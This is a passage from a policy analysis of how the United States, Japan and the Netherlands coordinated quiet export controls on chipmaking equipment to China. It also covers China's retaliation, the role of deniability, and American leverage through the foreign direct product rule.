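The Semiconductor Industry Association observed a year before the understanding that member states could interpret "public security" as they saw fit, since their laws did not define it, but that none had yet used it for controls aimed at one country. The association also thought that France and Germany had no national authority to control chip technology unilaterally. This underestimated their powers, at least over emerging technologies in general. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names both countries among several that have since adopted national lists for such technologies.

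Under Articles 9 and 10, the Dutch government had to notify the Commission and the other member states, which could then adopt the same licence requirement. Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so straight away. No government had used this provision before, and few countries had the equipment, so most member states had no immediate reason to control it.

The Dutch licence requirement does not apply to shipments within the EU, so an exporter could in principle move goods to a member state without a matching control and send them to China from there. The Commission calls this practice "forum shopping". The risk is small for complete lithography machines, which only ASML makes in the EU and which are hard to ship unnoticed, but it is greater for parts and software.

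The EU eventually added the items to its own control list, although Wassenaar had not added them to its list. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission treated these as a sufficient basis for using Article 17. The new European list took effect on 15 November 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) records that the control on the best immersion machines then moved from the Dutch list to the European one. The Dutch kept their national control on the older models that they had added in 2024.

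This is good evidence that blocked forums mattered. Once a public, common list was available, the Dutch government accepted it for the machines it had first controlled alone. But this came nearly three years after the Washington talks, and the commitment came from EU members rather than all 42 Wassenaar members. The commitment also covered only the list. National authorities still decide on individual licences, and the Dutch government did not have to disclose any promises it may have made to the US government about them.

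### The Trade and Technology Council and Chip 4

The United States also took part in two newer forums that dealt with chips or export controls, but neither included all three governments with the key machines.

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council discussed closer cooperation on export controls. In November 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public which areas and priorities the two sides should work on, and how dual-use controls were developing in other countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied with a survey of foreign export control systems. This work was preparatory and did not extend to agreeing on a threshold for immersion machines.

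Japan had no seat in the Council, and the Netherlands took part only through the European Union. The EU could not promise how the Dutch government would decide a licence application, and at the time it had no clear way to put immersion DUV on its common list without Wassenaar. Even if American officials had worked through the Council, they would have needed the Dutch government's agreement, which they could seek directly.

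Chip 4 was a proposed group of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, described it as a new semiconductor working group that some saw as a possible "rough draft" of an export control regime. They thought its members might agree to coordinate supply chains but would find tougher controls on China much harder to accept, because companies use their Chinese revenue to pay for research. The paper came out a week after the American rules of October 2022 and three months before the Washington talks, so it predicts resistance rather than reporting failed negotiations.

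Chip 4 also had the wrong members for a deal on lithography. It would have brought in Japan but not the Netherlands, and its other two members, South Korea and Taiwan, had a strong interest as buyers of the equipment. Companies from both ran advanced chip plants in China, and soon after October 2022 Washington gave them one-year authorisations to keep equipping those plants. In talks on equipment controls, the South Korean and Taiwanese governments would have had good reason to ask Japan for similar protection. Washington dealt with their concerns separately, which avoided giving them a say in the terms for ASML and Nikon.

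### Few suppliers, few vetoes

Reinsch gave a more general reason for keeping the group small. He argued that because only a few countries produce each sophisticated technology, it makes sense for them to control it through a "mini-regime" of their own. Such a group can reach consensus more easily and still include every relevant supplier. He thought the United States had in effect done this for chipmaking tools.

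A large consensus body can be much less likely to reach agreement than a small one. If each member had an independent 2 percent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass about 94 percent of the time with three members and about 43 percent with 42. Real objections are not independent, and Russia's was close to certain. But each of the extra 39 members would have had a veto, and none of them made a lithography machine that competed with those the allies wanted to control.

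Wassenaar has many members, but they do not cover the whole chip industry. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are outside it, although they base their semiconductor controls closely on its list. A wider forum could therefore have included governments with little to contribute and still left out some that mattered.

The main objection is that the three governments did not control every useful supplier. CSIS itself argued that Germany and South Korea needed to join, because Germany is a leader in key components for chipmaking machines and South Korea has a small but sophisticated equipment industry. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, had also pointed out that Chinese customers had some alternatives to American tools, including deposition equipment from Japan and from a European company in Singapore, and measuring equipment from several places outside the United States.

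The German components matter less for complete machines than for China's attempts to build its own. When the Dutch government refuses a licence for an ASML machine, the German parts inside it also stay in Europe, but the refusal cannot stop a German company from sending parts directly to a Chinese lithography firm such as SMEE. A German export control would have been a more direct way to stop those parts than the American blacklisting of SMEE. This gap was unlikely to defeat the agreement quickly. CSIS estimated that SMEE was more than fifteen years behind Dutch and Japanese firms in the chips its machines could produce.

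South Korea was a more immediate concern for the promise on backfilling, because its firms might replace some American tools but could not replace ASML's. The argument from few suppliers is weaker for deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment, which comes from more companies in more countries than advanced lithography does. Each type of equipment added to the list makes it more likely that a group of three leaves out an important supplier.

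The United States, Japan and the Netherlands could make a useful start without Germany or South Korea. CSIS thought their deal had given them years to bring in others. If they had waited for those countries to join, ASML could have kept shipping its best immersion machines to Chinese plants.

The small number of suppliers explains well why the group was small, especially for lithography, but not why it worked so quietly. Three governments could have met on a fixed schedule and published their agreement, and could have organised this more easily than a larger group. Reinsch wanted something like this, with mini-regimes becoming a lasting structure, and regarded the deals with individual producers as a short-term workaround.

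## Secrecy, deniability and the fear of Chinese retaliation

CSIS thought the White House would have welcomed a signing ceremony for the January 2023 understanding, but the allies wanted secrecy. The usual explanation is that The Hague and Tokyo were afraid of China. DutchNews.nl's *Details of Dutch US chip technology deal sketchy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were reluctant to speak because of concerns about Chinese retaliation. CSIS inferred the same motive. Neither source proves it, and Rutte gave a different reason, the sensitivity of the technology. Still, the fear was reasonable. It is less clear how silence could have helped, since Bloomberg reported the deal on the day the talks ended.

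### What the allies had to lose

After China's ambassador threatened consequences, Schreinemacher (2023) told parliament in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* that trade between the Netherlands and China had come to €73 billion in 2021. China accounted for around 15 percent of ASML's sales in 2022, and ASML had sold Chinese customers more than €8 billion of DUV machines since 2014, according to the South China Morning Post's *China protests over Dutch plan to cut chip access*. But a Chinese boycott of ASML would have hurt Chinese chipmakers at least as much as the company. The Netherlands was more vulnerable in the rest of its trade, where China could more easily find other partners.

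Japan had more at stake in the equipment itself. About a third of overseas sales of Japanese-made chip machinery went to China in 2022, according to the same article, which cites Nikkei Asia. China had also restricted exports to Japan before. In 2010, after a clash in disputed waters of the East China Sea, it temporarily suspended exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in high-power magnets, which shook Japan's electronics industry. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, write that Tokyo's later efforts to depend less on Chinese rare earths have had mixed success. Japan's car industry, which needs such minerals, generates almost 3 percent of national income, according to Semafor. A dispute over Tokyo Electron's machines could therefore cost Toyota much more than it costs Tokyo Electron.

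Reynolds and Goodman (2023) studied eight cases of Chinese economic coercion between 2010 and 2021. The triggers included the arrest of a fishing boat captain, a Nobel Peace Prize, an American missile defence system in South Korea, a visit by the Dalai Lama and the opening of a Taiwanese office in Lithuania. None was an export control, and most were highly visible political acts. An official in The Hague or Tokyo could reasonably have concluded that a public agreement risked retaliation. The list is weak evidence for this, though, because it contains only cases in which China retaliated. It doesn't show how often China let public acts pass or punished quiet ones without anyone noticing.

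Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, argued that the Dutch should bring the rest of Europe into the controls, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation. China would find it harder to punish 27 countries than one, so acting together was another way to seek protection. But the other countries would have had to join openly, and in early 2023 that would have taken far longer than the Dutch were prepared to wait.

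### What each kind of silence could do

The allies hid the terms of their agreement, declined to admit that it existed, and wrote country-neutral rules that they presented as national decisions. The leak affected these three practices very differently, though people often describe them all as secrecy.

Keeping the terms secret was still of some use after the leak. Beijing knew from the press that the deal covered some immersion machines, but not which ones, how strictly officials would review licence applications, or what the allies had refused to do. A government that wants to retaliate in proportion needs some idea of its losses, and China had to wait until 8 March for an outline of the Dutch rules and until 30 June for the technical thresholds. The licensing policy was probably the term most worth hiding, because the allies could not have described a promise to refuse most Chinese applications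 as country-neutral.

Chinese companies prepared even though the terms were hidden, because they only had to know that restrictions were coming. Uncertainty about which machines would be restricted may have led them to buy more kinds. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* reports that Chinese firms rushed to stockpile older immersion machines, which the Dutch government did not control until September 2024.

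By declining to acknowledge their deal, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deprived Chinese diplomats of an official text to attack, though they could not hide the deal from China. In April 2023, for example, China asked in the World Trade Organization's Council for Trade in Goods whether the agreement existed. Its representative also asked whether the three countries should notify WTO members of the deal so that members could review it, and suggested that the three were keeping a low profile because they knew it broke WTO rules (Feng, 2023, *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify if They Have Reached Chip Export*).

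None of the three answered the question. The United States said the council was no place to discuss national security. Japan said it acted under its own Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The European Union, speaking for the Netherlands, said a Dutch ministerial order would appear before the summer and that EU law allowed such national measures. Each could point to domestic law, and nobody had to defend a joint policy. This worked less well once the rules were published, because their timing was evidence of the agreement. At another meeting of the council, China asked the three to explain their "synchronized" controls on the same sector, the trade newsletter WTTL reported.

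Country-neutral rules were the only one of these devices that the leak hardly affected, because the governments had not yet published any rules. In her letter of 21 April, Schreinemacher used the term ("landen-neutrale maatregelen") and said that the cabinet was discussing the measures with other countries, including China. When the order appeared in June, she said, "We've taken this step on national security grounds" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

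Besides denying that Japan had a target, Nishimura told reporters on 31 March that the draft rules were not coordinated with the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023). This is hard to reconcile with his statement on 31 January that he had exchanged views with Raimondo and that Japan would act "while considering trends in other countries", according to METI's transcript. The rules were also not neutral in effect. Exports to China needed official approval, while trade officials said in the South China Morning Post's *Japan restricts chipmaking equipment exports as US seeks to contain China* that about 40 favoured trading partners, including Taiwan and Singapore, would not be affected.

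Outsiders still saw the neutral rules as aimed at China. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Polish research institute OSW, describes the Netherlands in its subtitle as joining "the anti-Chinese coalition". But the rules' neutrality was still useful. It allowed officials to approve some sales to China without appearing to retreat, and it left room for ordinary diplomacy. Japan's foreign minister flew to Beijing the day after the draft rules came out, on the first such visit in more than three years.

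Claiming to have acted independently was a flawed way for the Dutch to protect themselves, because Beijing would have had more reason to punish them if it had believed the claim. Chinese officials instead blamed Washington. When China's foreign ministry protested to The Hague in March 2023, its spokeswoman Mao Ning also criticised "some individual countries" for threatening their allies. So the allies may have benefited less from seeming independent than from leaving China free to treat them as victims of American pressure.

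### Why an open secret can still reduce pressure

Austin Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) examines why governments refuse to acknowledge things their rivals already know. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought Western air forces, and American leaders knew but did not publicise it. Carson argues that both sides wanted to keep the war limited, and that public knowledge of the fighting would have put each government under pressure at home to escalate. Keeping quiet let each side control its response and signal that it still respected the limits. He calls this "tacit collusion" because the rivals cooperate without ever agreeing to.

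The argument extends to secrets that have already come out. *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich 2018), an article on covert operations, separates visibility from acknowledgement, because an act can be obvious to everyone while the government behind it declines to acknowledge it. For example, President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about a British covert operation in Yemen to send its leaders a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich argue that such open secrecy helped to prevent escalation during the Cold War by letting governments avoid pressure to respond, and that it also let them show resolve. The leak of January 2023 may have similarly helped Washington, which got credit for the deal without embarrassing its allies with an announcement.

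In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*), Carson suggested that the logic could apply to trade. He said that two states might both keep quiet about trade discrimination because publicity could "rob them of control" over the dispute. He offered this as a possible extension and did not test it.

Carson's theory fits the chip controls only in part, because tacit collusion requires both sides to keep quiet and China did not. It protested to both allies, and its state broadcaster publicised the challenge at the WTO, according to Ip in *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US*. China may still have shared an interest in keeping its response limited. The theory also depends on domestic audiences that push leaders to escalate, and outsiders can't easily judge how strong that push is in China. It is plausible, on this theory, that an unacknowledged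 deal drew a milder response than a declared one would have, but the theory does not show that this happened.

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson study how international organisations handle information that would harm its owner if it became widely known, such as intelligence or company data. Almost half of the organisations they examined had procedures for keeping it confidential. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, for example, persuaded the United States to hand over intelligence by promising to protect it. Carnegie and Carson focus on evidence of rule-breaking rather than retaliation, but their findings show that CoCom's secrecy was not unusual. A wish to hide the terms therefore cannot explain why the allies did without a standing forum.

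Deniability is a better explanation than secrecy. An organisation can keep its documents secret, but it would struggle to hide its membership and purpose. Japan could say that 23 new entries on a control list were not aimed at any particular country. That claim would have been much harder to defend if Japan had sat on a committee for controlling chip equipment whose only other members were the United States and the Netherlands.

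### What China did

China's recorded responses range from diplomatic notes to a halt in exports. Many of the stronger ones had little to do with Dutch or Japanese chip controls.

| Date | Chinese action | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Formal protest to the Dutch government | The Dutch plan for controls, announced the day before |
| 3–4 April 2023 | Questions to all three governments at the WTO | The January 2023 understanding |
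| 23 May 2023 | Demand that Japan drop its controls | Japan's final rules, issued that day |
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports, from 1 August | Probably chip controls in general, American and allied |
| 20 October 2023 | Licences for some graphite exports, from 1 December | More likely the American rules tightened three days earlier |
| Summer 2024 | Private warnings to Japan | Possible further Japanese controls |
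| 3 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | American controls of the previous day |
| 4 October 2025 | Halt to exports by Nexperia's Chinese operation | The Dutch intervention in the company |
| 6 January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports to Japan's military | Japan's statements on Taiwan |
| April 2026 | Regulations against foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction | Mainly American rules that reach firms abroad |

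The protests responded directly to the allied controls but did the allies no harm. Ambassador Tan Jian gave the Dutch a sharper warning in a newspaper interview on 20 March 2023, saying the controls would "not be without consequences" and that China "won't just swallow this", according to Bermingham's *Beijing envoy warns Dutch of retaliation for chip curbs*. He declined to speculate about countermeasures. Schreinemacher told parliament that the ambassador was responsible for his own words and that the cabinet would keep talking to China. In May the Chinese commerce ministry called Japan's rules an abuse of export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), but again announced no penalty.

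China's export controls on gallium and germanium are the hardest case to interpret. Both metals go into specialised chips and other electronics, and China dominates their production. China announced the controls three days after the Dutch government published its order and three weeks before Japan's rules took effect, so they look like a response to the allies. But the United States was preparing to tighten its own rules at the time, and China had reason to warn it. The purpose is harder to establish because China required licences for every destination, cited national security and named no target, just as the Netherlands and Japan had done. Chinese officials were using the same kind of deniability as the governments they were criticising. If there was any mutual restraint of the sort Carson describes, these controls are the best candidate for it.

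By contrast, China named the United States as the target of its December 2024 ban, which it announced one day after new American controls. It did not impose a similar ban on the Netherlands or Japan, although both had been restricting chip equipment exports for more than a year.

China's warning to Japan in 2024 is the clearest evidence that the fear of retaliation was well founded. People familiar with the matter told Leonard and colleagues that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened their Japanese counterparts with severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota privately told Japanese officials that it feared losing access to minerals essential for making cars. Tokyo took this seriously, partly because of Toyota's size and its investment in a chip campus that the Taiwanese company TSMC was building in Japan. American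 officials were working with Japan on a plan to secure mineral supplies, while keeping in reserve the threat of applying American rules to Japanese firms.

China's warning to Japan was also private until it leaked. A public ultimatum would have made it harder for Tokyo to give way and for Beijing to do nothing if Tokyo refused. China does not appear to have cut off mineral exports to Japan over the chip equipment controls afterwards.

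China did restrict supplies to Japan in January 2026, but over Taiwan. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had told parliament in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is one of the legal conditions for using its armed forces. China discouraged travel to Japan, stopped seafood imports and then banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users or for any purpose that would strengthen Japan's military. The day after that ban, it opened an anti-dumping investigation into dichlorosilane, a chemical used in chipmaking, and the timing connects the investigation with the Taiwan dispute. The episode fits the idea that China punishes public statements more severely than quiet rules, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that China cares more about Taiwan than about lithography.

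China's regulations of April 2026 let its authorities forbid foreign companies operating in China to comply with foreign laws that reach improperly beyond their own territory. They were aimed chiefly at American practice, especially the foreign direct product rule. ASML could face conflicting orders if the United States told it to stop a sale and China told it not to comply. An article in Just Security argues that allied controls matching the American ones would solve this, because the United States would no longer need to apply its own rule to allied firms and China would have no basis for using its regulations against them. The article advocates a new export control regime, which is a reason to treat its conclusion with caution, but its narrow legal point is sound. When ASML refuses a sale under the Dutch order, it is obeying Dutch law about exports from the Netherlands. Allied governments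 first presented the controls as national decisions for diplomatic reasons, but doing so may now also give companies some legal protection.

The MATCH Act would weaken that cover by setting a deadline after which American rules would apply to allied firms. After reports in July 2026 that the act would go into the annual US defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington directed its complaint at the United States, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

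### Nexperia and the exposure of American pressure

In 2025 a Dutch court published evidence of American pressure on the Dutch government, in a dispute that brought swift Chinese retaliation. The dispute concerned Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. It produces many of the wafers in Europe but sends most of them to Dongguan, in southern China, to be cut up and packaged.

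The United States put Wingtech on its trade blacklist in December 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which added Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to give himself power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared its technology and production capacity would leave Europe. In early October, at the request of Nexperia executives, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

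On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operation and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production.

The Dutch government announced its intervention on 12 October, and the court's record became public two days later. It showed that American officials had told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption from the blacklist. Karremans maintained that he had acted on his own judgement, because of serious problems in how the company was run. The record does not disprove this, since a government under foreign pressure can still have its own reasons. But it made his account harder to defend and gave Chinese officials a document to quote.

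China stopped the exports eight days before the Dutch government announced anything and ten days before the court record came out, so exposure of the American pressure cannot have caused the retaliation. The lack of an announcement did not prevent it either, because Wingtech knew at once what had happened to its company. China eased the export ban in November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met and Washington agreed to suspend its ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, though the court's measures stayed in place.

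The Nexperia dispute is a poor guide to what would have happened if the January 2023 understanding had been published. The Dutch took control of a Chinese investor's property and a court removed a Chinese executive, whereas export controls only stop a Chinese customer from buying something it wants. China could also target Nexperia unusually precisely because the company's own packaging plant was in China. It has no comparable way to retaliate against ASML, whose machines it wants to keep buying.

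The partial withdrawal of ASML's licence at the start of 2024 is a closer comparison because it concerned export controls, although it was a small case involving one licence and a few customers. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch had acted at the Biden administration's request. According to Stars and Stripes (2024), Ambassador Tan told the Dutch newspaper NRC that same month that China would respond if the Americans behaved "in a hegemonic manner", but that its relationship with the EU "should not be affected". He added that Washington was pressing its allies. The publicity about American pressure seems to have given him a reason to blame Washington rather than the Netherlands.

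### Did quiet dealing reduce retaliation?

The case that quiet talks limited Chinese retaliation rests on the gap between China's threats and its actions. Chinese officials threatened both the Netherlands and Japan, but China imposed no economic penalty on either that was clearly a response to the 2023 rules. Its open mineral ban targeted the United States. Chinese diplomats also continued to distinguish between Washington and its allies, which would have been awkward if Rutte and Kishida had stood beside Biden at a signing ceremony. The rules' neutral wording also let Beijing accept the controls without seeming to tolerate an insult.

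China's need for chipmaking machines is a competing explanation. Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said in March 2023 that China was in a dilemma, because if it retaliated "the damage will be doubled". Chinese chipmakers were then buying as much Dutch and Japanese equipment as they could, and the Dutch rules left older immersion machines available. China could have lost access to those too if it had punished the Netherlands. Zhang (2019), in *Cautious Bully*, found similar reasoning in the unrelated South China Sea dispute, where Beijing weighed its need to appear resolute against the economic cost of coercion.

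If dependence was what mattered, China should also have been cautious about openly announced controls, and at first it was. The United States announced its October 2022 rules publicly, and China's first formal response was a complaint to the WTO that December. It did not tell operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the American memory maker Micron until May 2023. This suggests that publicity alone did not bring quick retaliation.

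Dependence does not fully explain China's restraint over chip equipment either. China still needed Dutch and Japanese machines when it halted Nexperia's exports in October 2025 in a dispute over ownership, and when it restricted supplies to Japan in January 2026 in a dispute over Taiwan. The way the allies presented the chip controls may have contributed to its restraint, or Beijing may have considered the controls less important than those disputes.

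China's need for chipmaking machines probably did more to limit retaliation than the allies' silence did. Quiet dealing may have helped a little, mostly because it let China blame Washington and avoid a public test of its resolve. Its effect can't be measured, because no ally adopted the same controls with a public signing, and the Netherlands and Japan used all three forms of silence together. Records of China's deliberations would help, but they are not available.

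The allies' controls were less restrictive than the American ones, perhaps partly because the allies feared China. If Dutch and Japanese officials wrote milder rules to avoid retaliation, then China's threats had already had some effect, and the absence of a heavier penalty is weak evidence that secrecy worked.

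## American leverage over allied suppliers

The United States could claim legal control over the allies' chipmaking machines, which gave it leverage even though China could threaten their trade. Under the foreign direct product rule, American officials can require a licence for goods that a foreign company makes in its own country and exports. In the summer of 2024, they warned Japan and the Netherlands that they might use the rule against Tokyo Electron and ASML. In December they issued a version broad enough to cover almost any chipmaking machine in the world, but exempted both countries. These events are the best public evidence of how American pressure on the two allies worked, although they came well over a year after the January 2023 understanding.

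### How a foreign machine comes under American law

The United States introduced the foreign direct product rule in 1959, according to Silicon UK's *US Considers Further Chip Restrictions For China*. It became important for allied chip companies near the end of the first Trump administration, when officials required suppliers around the world to get a licence before making chips for Huawei. Triolo (2024) notes that the requirement covered TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC came under American law because it made its chips with American equipment. The rules of October 2022 used the same method for advanced chips bound for China, but not for the machines that make chips.

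The United States closed that gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Whether a foreign exporter needs an American licence depends on what is in the machine, who will receive it and where the shipment starts.

The machine must belong to a listed type of equipment and have one of three links with American technology:

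- The company made it directly from certain kinds of American technology or software.
- It came from a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology.
- It contains a part, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

The link through chips is by far the broadest, because modern machines are full of them. American tools are so common in chip plants that the Bureau tells exporters to presume any given chip was made with at least one. An exporter whose machine contains a chip has to resolve this doubt before shipping. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* concluded that the United States could conceivably use the rule to control every chipmaking machine made by any company in the world.

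For the equipment covered by the new rule, the Bureau also dropped the 25 percent threshold for American components that had kept the 2018 EUV sale outside its jurisdiction. One American chip inside a machine is enough to give the Bureau jurisdiction over it.

The rule also depends on the buyer. One version covers the most advanced equipment and applies when the exporter knows that the machine is going to Macau or to any of 24 countries, including China. Another covers a much longer list, including tools that are also useful for older chips, but only in sales involving certain blacklisted companies. Under this version, knowledge includes having reason to know, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by failing to ask.

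Finally, the exporter checks whether it is exempt. Companies can ship from 33 listed countries without an American licence, unless they or their parent companies are headquartered in China or another restricted country. For the most advanced equipment, the same applies to an unlisted country if its government has put the machine on its own control list and follows the same licensing policy as Washington. The exemption depends on where the exporter is located, so ASML cannot take it to a country outside the list. According to CSIS, the company had threatened to leave the Netherlands in early 2024, and the new rule made leaving less attractive, which benefited the Dutch government even though it disliked the American law in principle.

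A company that ignores the rule risks a fine, but a big supplier could afford it. The largest administrative penalty in the Bureau's history was $300 million as of December 2024, according to CSIS. Bloomberg Law's *ASML's China Sales Surge Highlights Risk of Tighter US Curbs* (2024) reports that China provided nearly half of ASML's revenue in the second quarter of 2024. The trade blacklist is a more serious danger because American suppliers need a licence to sell a listed company anything it depends on. Washington added 140 names to the blacklist alongside the new rule, including some in Japan and South Korea, so companies in allied countries can be listed too.

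### A supplier's choice in invented numbers

A small example with invented numbers shows why suppliers find it hard to stop selling and how much pressure it takes to change their minds. Suppose that three suppliers in three countries make interchangeable tools. Chinese orders bring a total profit of 12, split equally among the suppliers that sell. Each country also gains security worth 9, but only if all three suppliers hold back, because any one of them can meet all of China's needs. The table shows the combined payoff for one supplier and its country.

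| What the other two do | Payoff from selling | Payoff from holding back | Penalty or reward that reverses the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 12 | 9 | More than 3 |
| One sells, one holds back | 6 | 0 | More than 6 |
| Both sell | 4 | 0 | More than 4 |

In every row, a supplier does better by selling than by holding back. Even when both competitors have stopped, selling gains it an extra 3. Left alone, all three suppliers therefore sell and end up with 4 each, although they would have had 9 each if they had all held back.

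A penalty for selling or a reward for holding back can reverse this, and the two add up. If a supplier trusts both competitors to stop, a penalty of 2 plus a reward of 2 is enough. If it expects one of them to keep selling, it needs more than 6 to make up for the lost business. A believable promise not to backfill therefore halves the pressure Washington has to apply.

The example treats each supplier and its country as a single actor. A company that cared only about profit would lose 12 by joining two competitors that had already stopped selling, so its government has to make the decision for it. The numbers also fit deposition and etching tools better than EUV machines, because a rival could quickly take lost sales of those tools, while only ASML makes EUV machines.

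### Private threats and separate talks

Publicity makes it harder for an ally to give in to a threat. Suppose that giving in publicly adds 2 to an ally's losses, through criticism at home and trouble with China. In the table's first row, the penalty then has to exceed 5 instead of 3 for the ally to comply. An ally that gives in privately can still present the control as its own decision, which is hard to do once newspapers have reported the threat.

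A public threat also creates problems for the country making it. If Washington backs down, other allies will take its next warning less seriously, but carrying out the threat loses goodwill and gives foreign companies a reason to design American parts out of their machines. When the warning is private, officials can settle for less without obviously retreating.

It is less clear why Washington should deal with its allies one at a time. In the example, once the American supplier has stopped, two allies that could make binding commitments to each other would both stop too, without any threat, because each would get 9 instead of 6. Talking as a group could make an agreement easier to reach.

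Washington can get better terms by negotiating with each ally separately. Together, the Netherlands and Japan could insist on a shorter control list or on their companies' right to keep repairing machines in China, and the United States could not get their equipment elsewhere. An ally negotiating alone has to worry that the other will settle first and leave it to face American pressure by itself. Washington left the three-way meeting of January 2023 until last, which let it bargain with each ally separately and then give each some assurance about the other. Officials may also have chosen this order simply because the two allies had different laws and different companies to protect.

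### From the July threat to the December exemption

By 2024 the US government wanted stricter controls than the Netherlands and Japan had adopted in 2023. American companies could not repair restricted machines already in China, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could. Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department visited both countries to try to expand the agreement.

On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the administration had told its allies it was considering using the foreign direct product rule if the two companies kept giving China access to advanced technology. The allies saw this as "draconian", according to Semafor, and were reluctant to change their policies before the American presidential election in November.

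Two weeks later the threat seemed to recede. A draft of the new rule would exempt Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and more than 30 other countries, according to sources cited in RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. ASML's shares rose 6.5 percent that morning, and Tokyo Electron's closed 7.4 percent higher. CEPA, a Washington think tank, said officials had "backtracked" after making threats. It also blamed the reports of a threat for sharp falls in American chip shares, including a 7.8 percent drop at Applied Materials, so the publicity had hurt some of the companies Washington was trying to help.

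But the administration had not given up the threat. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, Tokyo Electron Dodge New US Chip Export Rules, For Now* (2024) reported on the day of the reported exemption that the plans might change. In September, Leonard and colleagues reported that officials were still using the rule as leverage in private, though they had not invoked it against Japan or other key allies. A senior official preferred a diplomatic solution but would not rule out using the rule. The exemption was useful in these talks because it existed only in a draft and Washington could still withdraw it.

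Washington was negotiating to get the allies to match both its original controls, especially on repairs, and new measures it was preparing on memory chips, equipment and particular Chinese companies. Its help with Japan's mineral supplies was a reward to go with the penalty.

On 13 August Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, both California Democrats, urged the administration to use "all forms of leverage available" on allies, and said they would if necessary support tariffs on allied tools that competed with American ones. But they also objected to further unilateral controls, because they thought such controls were harming American companies. Officials therefore had a strong reason to get an allied agreement before tightening American rules.

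The Dutch government extended its licence requirement to older immersion machines that September. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, still expected more American pressure. "The question is what is right for the Netherlands?" he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *ASML Chief Sees US Pushing for More China Chip Restrictions* (2024).

The final rule took effect on 2 December. A supplement to the rule lists 33 exempted countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. It omits Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel and South Korea, although the July draft would have exempted South Korea. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, had the same names when checked a year later.

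The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that governments on the exemption list belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the key equipment. This does not explain why it left out South Korea, which belongs to Wassenaar and can also control equipment outside the regimes' lists. American officials gave CSIS a more convincing reason, which was that the exemption was an incentive for Seoul to join the agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

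CSIS describes the rule as stricter than its text in two respects. It says Japanese and Dutch companies are exempt only while their governments apply controls equivalent to the American ones, but the text sets that condition only for countries not on the exemption list. Japan could loosen its controls and stay exempt until Washington amended the list. CSIS also describes South Korea's equipment exports as fully subject to the rule. The most advanced equipment does need an American licence unless Seoul adopts equivalent controls. But when a South Korean company exports from home to the specially marked blacklisted companies, it needs a licence for only one category on the longer list, and only if Seoul has no equivalent control.

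Washington's new lithography thresholds matched those the Netherlands had already set. Government sources told CSIS that the thresholds would cover machines that performed at least as well as ASML's NXT:2000i, the model at which ASML expected the 2023 Dutch order to begin. The United States had less success in restricting repairs. Fortune (2025) reported in February that officials of the new Trump administration had met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts to ask for limits on engineers who maintained equipment in China. The Biden administration had wanted the same limits before it made its threat.

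### South Korean factories in China

The United States had a more direct hold over South Korea, because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China with American tools. After the October 2022 rules, the Commerce Department gave both companies one-year waivers to keep supplying these plants. As the waivers neared their end, Estevez said the department intended to extend them for another year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Korea’s CHIPS Concerns are Mildly Assuaged*.

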